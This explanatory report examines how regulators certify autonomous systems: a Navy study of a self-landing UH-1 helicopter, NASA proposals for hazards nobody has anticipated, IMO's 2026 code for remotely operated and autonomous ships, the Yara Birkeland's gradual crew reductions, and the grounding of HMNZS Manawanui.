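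The certificate shows that a regulator can approve a passenger aircraft with no pilot, but outsiders cannot judge from it how safe the aircraft is. Even 40,000 flights without a fatal crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that such crashes happen less than about once in 13,000 flights. A regulator has to rely on the failure analysis to support a limit anywhere near one in 10 million hours, and other countries' regulators would want to examine that analysis themselves.

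### A helicopter that chose its own landing sites

The US Navy certifies an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot or operator will make the decisions. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, examines what happens to that process when software makes the decisions. The paper uses records from a UH-1 helicopter that Aurora Flight Sciences had equipped to deliver supplies to US Marines. The software scanned the ground with lidar, picked a landing spot and landed, while a test pilot on board watched and could take over.

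The first six flights, mostly over prepared sites in Virginia, tested whether the software met its contract requirements. It had to find a flat, clear area and avoid obstacles the size of an 18-inch equipment case. When someone drove a golf cart into the landing area during the approach, it had to break off and fly away. The software made 33 landings with no safety problems. But once it had found an acceptable spot, it stopped looking for a better one, and on one flight it chose places close to a road and to people on the ground.

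In spring 2018 the helicopter flew 15 times during a Marine exercise in the Californian desert and made 46 more landings. It coped well with dust thick enough to hide the ground from a pilot. Plants caused more trouble because the software treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, including shrubs and tumbleweed that a pilot would have dismissed. On one flight, Marines had marked the landing place with sandbags, as their procedures require, so the software chose a different spot to avoid them. On another, the Marines needed water and the software could not find anywhere to land, so the test pilot landed by hand.

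None of the decisions made by Aurora's autonomous helicopter system would have been unsafe, but senior officers who approve helicopter commanders agreed unanimously that it was not fit to make a commander's decisions. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would refuse to clear it for the mission. The system was cautious partly by design, because the contract called for a much larger clear area than the helicopter needs. Aurora had also built it as a demonstration, and newer software would probably be better at telling a shrub from a rock.

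Refusing to land could be fatal for an air taxi with a nearly empty battery, though it is only a nuisance for a helicopter with plenty of fuel and a pilot on board. The test record is also limited evidence of safety, because the true rate of unsafe landings could be as high as about 4% even with none in 79, and because the test pilot had taken over on some of the difficult approaches.

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) found a mismatch between the two approvals that a crewed flight needs. Engineers test an aircraft against fixed requirements, but a commanding officer qualifies a pilot only after coming to trust that person's judgement when plans go wrong. Software that replaces the pilot has to pass both tests, and nobody has an agreed version of the second for a machine. The paper suggests certifying what the system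 will not do. The software could make its own decisions within set limits on slope, wind, space and engine power, but if it reached a limit, it would have to fall back on a known response, such as flying away. The limits are useful only if the sensors measure these conditions correctly, so Costello also ran simulations to find the point at which sensor errors make the software's information too inaccurate for it to decide safely.

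### Hazards that nobody has listed

The failure analysis, the safety-intent argument and the Navy researchers' limits all require someone to think of the danger first. McCormick and colleagues, most of them at NASA, warn that new kinds of aircraft may have hazards that even experienced safety engineers do not anticipate. Existing methods work well largely because their users have spent decades studying accidents to conventional aircraft. Pilotless air taxis combine new propulsion, new automation and new air traffic procedures, so those engineers have less relevant experience, and an aircraft can meet every standard and still have a flaw that nobody knew to look for.

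McCormick and colleagues propose introducing new features gradually, where people can tolerate the risk. A pilotless crop sprayer can crash in an empty field without hurting anyone, and engineers can learn from the wreckage. Supervising many aircraft at once might start with cargo flights. Elroy Air's uncrewed freight aircraft roughly followed this approach in August 2026, when the helicopter company Bristow flew it in demonstrations in Louisiana. They also want manufacturers to report incidents fully to regulators, competitors and the public, as airlines and aircraft makers already do after accidents, so that every other company can add one company's unexpected failure to its own list of possible failures.

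## The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping safety, adopted a code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships. The code is voluntary, and IMO does not plan to make it binding before 2032. In aviation, by contrast, authorities examine a pilotless aircraft before it may carry passengers. The *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian container ship, still has people on its bridge, although its owner once planned to run it autonomously from 2020.

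### The people maritime law expects on board

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers. SOLAS, the main safety treaty, requires the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) to ensure that the ship has enough crew, and the ship carries a document stating the minimum. Under the STCW convention on seafarers' training, the officer on watch must hold a certificate and be physically on the bridge or in a "directly associated location" such as the chartroom. The collision regulations (COLREG) require a lookout by sight and hearing.

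The preamble to the new code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), acknowledges that IMO's earlier rules all assumed at least a minimum crew on board.

### A lookout by sight and hearing

Rule 5 of COLREG requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so that the ship's officers can fully judge the situation and the risk of collision.

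Someone ashore who watches camera images and listens to microphones is using sight and hearing, and the rule does not specify where that person must be. SOLAS already allows hearing by electronic means, since it requires a ship with a fully enclosed bridge to have equipment that picks up other ships' sound signals and lets the officer tell their direction. But the rule lists sight and hearing separately from "all available means", which include radar, so a court could decide that a camera, like radar, aids a lookout but cannot replace one. The wording seems to favor allowing a remote lookout, but governments agreed on the rule in 1972, when hardly anyone imagined keeping a lookout from shore.

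Whether a remote lookout achieves the rule's purpose depends on the equipment. If a camera covers 90 degrees with an image 3,840 pixels wide, a boat 2 metres across and one nautical mile away appears only two or three pixels wide. A ship travelling at 12 knots would reach that boat in five minutes. A person on the bridge with normal eyesight would see slightly more detail than the camera shows, and could use binoculars. Zoomed in to 10 degrees, the camera would show the boat about 24 pixels wide but miss everything outside that view. At night, though, a thermal camera may reveal an unlit boat that nobody on the bridge could see.

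Regulators could test how far away a remote lookout can detect a small boat or hear a horn, and compare the results with those of a lookout on the bridge. Rule 5 does not give a detection distance to aim for, and designers of pilotless aircraft have the same difficulty with "see and avoid".

The words "at all times" are a bigger obstacle. If the connection fails while the ship is moving, the person ashore can't see or hear anything around it. Only software on board can then keep the lookout, and it is much less clear that software has "sight and hearing". The code keeps COLREG in full, adds that a navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness", and allows software to do this. But a voluntary code cannot amend COLREG, so a court may have to decide after an accident whether software can satisfy the lookout rule.

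### What the code covers and when it may bind

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It excludes warships. The code covers each remote or autonomous function separately, so a ship with a crew aboard can still fall under it, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

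IMO plans to start drafting a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, governments are supposed to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. Several delegations found this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*. The working group ran out of time to discuss how to collect the evidence, and IMO left that for its December 2026 meeting.

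Until the code is binding, it cannot release a ship from any treaty's requirements. If a ship meets a SOLAS requirement in a new way, its flag state has to record an exemption or an accepted equivalent on the ship's certificates, much as NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of the US car standards. The flag state's approval may not be enough for the ship to enter another country's waters. During the debate, one government reserved the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

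| Duty | Existing rules | Under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A qualified master | A human master at all times, who may be ashore if nobody is on board |
| Crew | A minimum number on board | A minimum number divided between ship and shore |
| Watch | An officer on or next to the bridge | An officer on board or ashore |
| Lookout | By sight and hearing | Unchanged |
| Fire | Detection and firefighting equipment, with a crew to use it | The same aims, with equipment that people can also control from shore |
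| Rescue | Help people in distress | Unchanged, but with rescue equipment that works without a crew |

The technical part of the code is "goal-based", which means it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the method to the designer. The goal for fire protection is that the safety systems work. Under that goal, a ship must have a means to detect, confirm and locate a fire, and detection and confirmation should be independent of each other. A sailor on a crewed ship can go and look when a smoke alarm sounds, while an uncrewed ship might use a heat sensor to detect the fire and a camera to confirm it.

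This lets designers use equipment that IMO did not foresee, but it leaves much to judgement. The code requires "adequate" connectivity and "ample time" for an operator to take over, without putting a number on either. A ship must be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be, and the applicant and the flag state agree on how to measure this. Two flag states could therefore accept very different ships, and owners can choose to register with the more lenient one. They cannot then carry that approval to a stricter state, because a ship's certificate lapses if it changes flag.

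### The shore centre and the master

The code treats a remote operations centre as part of the ship it operates. The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship, and inspectors have to test the two together. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, its approval may need to be reviewed. Remote operators must be at least as qualified as the STCW convention requires. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and both the centre and the ship must show which place that is. By comparison, the United States has no federal standards for the remote assistants who advise robotaxis.

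IMO's members disagreed about whether a remote operations centre counts as part of the bridge. The code lets a flag state treat the centre as a location "directly associated" with the bridge, so that an officer ashore can satisfy the watchkeeping rule. One delegation objected that nobody has enough experience of such centres to decide this, and that the code should not change binding watchkeeping requirements. The working group kept the provision, but the objection has some force. An officer in a chartroom who doubts the radar can walk a few steps to the bridge windows and look, which an officer in a distant centre cannot do.

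Every ship must have one human master at any time, though several may take turns during a voyage. The master approves the voyage plan, receives the ship's alarms and must have the means to intervene. The manning chapter sets no limit on how many ships one person may command at once.

Under the code, the master should be on board if anyone else is. Taken literally, this would require a master on board as soon as an uncrewed ship rescued someone from the water, which governments can hardly have intended. The rescue chapter assumes instead that survivors will talk to the centre by radio or similar means.

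Under the code, operators should also "always" be able and prepared to take over from the automation, as Uber expected of its safety drivers. The code states that watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive, but does not explain how.

### When the connection fails

The code handles a failing connection in stages.

1. A single fault should not reduce the connection's capacity, so the ship needs backup equipment.
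2. If one system stops working as designed but the ship as a whole is still within its approved limits, it may sail on.
3. If the ship goes outside those limits, it must enter a "fallback state", a safe condition that its designers have chosen and tested in advance.
4. If the fallback state is not enough, the crew or the shore centre follows an emergency plan.

The fallback state is the ship's counterpart to a car's minimal risk condition. The code does not prescribe a particular one, since the right choice depends on where the ship is. A ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current, and an anchor holds only where the water is shallow enough. Stopping may be the safest choice in open water but may block other ships in a narrow channel. The code therefore suggests having more than one fallback state if the risk assessment calls for it. It also requires that anchors can be dropped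 remotely or automatically.

A ship that loses contact after a security breach should also go into a fallback state and stay there until someone restores a secure connection. If intruders take over a shore centre, the company needs a separate way to cut that centre off.

The ship should alert its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the alert may depend on the connection that has just failed. The master ashore would then be legally responsible for a ship they could not monitor or control. Whoever approves the ship has to be satisfied that the automation can keep it safe, and avoid other ships, for as long as the connection is down.

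### *Yara Birkeland*'s shrinking crew

The fertiliser company Yara and the technology firm Kongsberg planned to sail the *Yara Birkeland* with a crew from late 2018, by remote control from 2019 and autonomously from 2020, as gCaptain's *World's First Zero Emission Fully Autonomous Ship Planned for 2020* reported. The electric ship carries containers between Norwegian ports, so Norway's own authorities decide who must be on board.

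Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever* reports that the ship's crew had fallen from five to three and was expected to fall to two once a technician moved ashore. The law still required people on the bridge.

The chief engineer's job was the first to move ashore because, according to Kongsberg, it already consisted largely of monitoring automated systems. The Norwegian Maritime Authority and DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, oversaw a trial before approving the change. By June 2026, one chief engineer in the shore centre looked after the *Yara Birkeland* and two electric cargo ships, the *Marit* and the *Therese*, according to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. SINTEF said approval had been difficult because the technology and the rules were immature and nobody had done this before.

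Supervision from shore also expanded in steps. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, operators gained approval to supervise one ship in July 2025 and two ships each in October 2025, and a three-ship trial began in February 2026. During the trial, the operator still worked with a bridge team on board each ship. With the engineer ashore, the *Yara Birkeland* probably has two people left on board.

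Navigation and mooring have been harder to automate. Yara said the ship could sail and dock by itself, but the crew still moored it by hand while engineers tested robotic arms. Kongsberg describes the arms as already mooring the ship. Yara had not yet begun testing the software meant to detect other ships and obstacles. The two-year trial meant to lead to certification was due to end in 2024, and Yara then expected it to be nearly complete by early 2026.

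The delay is partly a sign that the approval process works, since the authorities have let crew members leave only after testing what replaces them. It also means the ship's record so far provides little evidence about sailing without a crew.

### The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran aground on a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board. The bridge crew knew where they were but had left the autopilot on. Everyone survived, but the ship caught fire and sank the next day.

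At about 6:15 p.m., HMNZS Manawanui was half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at 6 knots as the crew prepared to turn, according to DCN. They moved the controls for the thrusters that steer the ship. gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* explains that these controls had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. The crew concluded that the thruster controls had failed, according to NZDF's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). They did not check whether the ship was under manual control, ABC News reported in *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*.

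HMNZS Manawanui hit the reef at 11 knots, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*. A ship covers half a nautical mile in five minutes at 6 knots, and in less than three at 11 knots. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Court of Inquiry Identifies Training in Loss of Survey Vessel* reports that the crew took more than ten minutes to regain control.

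In the first section's formula, the *Manawanui* crew's chance of noticing the problem was close to 1. They knew the reef was there because they were surveying it, and they could tell that the ship was not turning. They could have taken manual control immediately by switching off the autopilot. They failed at the last step, acting correctly in time, because they had misunderstood the fault. Although they were on board, they made the same kind of error as the Predator B crew at Nogales, who were working from the ground. That crew saw the aircraft losing altitude but did not realise that they had cut off its fuel.

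The navy's court of inquiry blamed human error, and its final report added twelve contributing factors (NZDF, *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa*, 2025). The Maritime Executive's account emphasises training. A better-trained crew would probably have checked the autopilot first. Crews switch off autopilots every day without anyone recording it, so the accident does not show that bridge crews are useless.

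The design also made the mistake easier to make. In most cars, pressing the brake cancels cruise control, so a driver who forgets it is on can still slow down. If moving the thruster controls had disconnected the autopilot in the same way, the crew's first reaction would have turned the ship, even though they had misunderstood the problem.

Under IMO's code, the means of overriding an autonomous or remote navigation system should similarly be simple, independent of that system and able to give a person control immediately. But the code excludes warships. Even after it becomes mandatory, it would not require this of a conventional cargo ship with the *Manawanui*'s controls, because an ordinary autopilot does not make a merchant ship autonomous.
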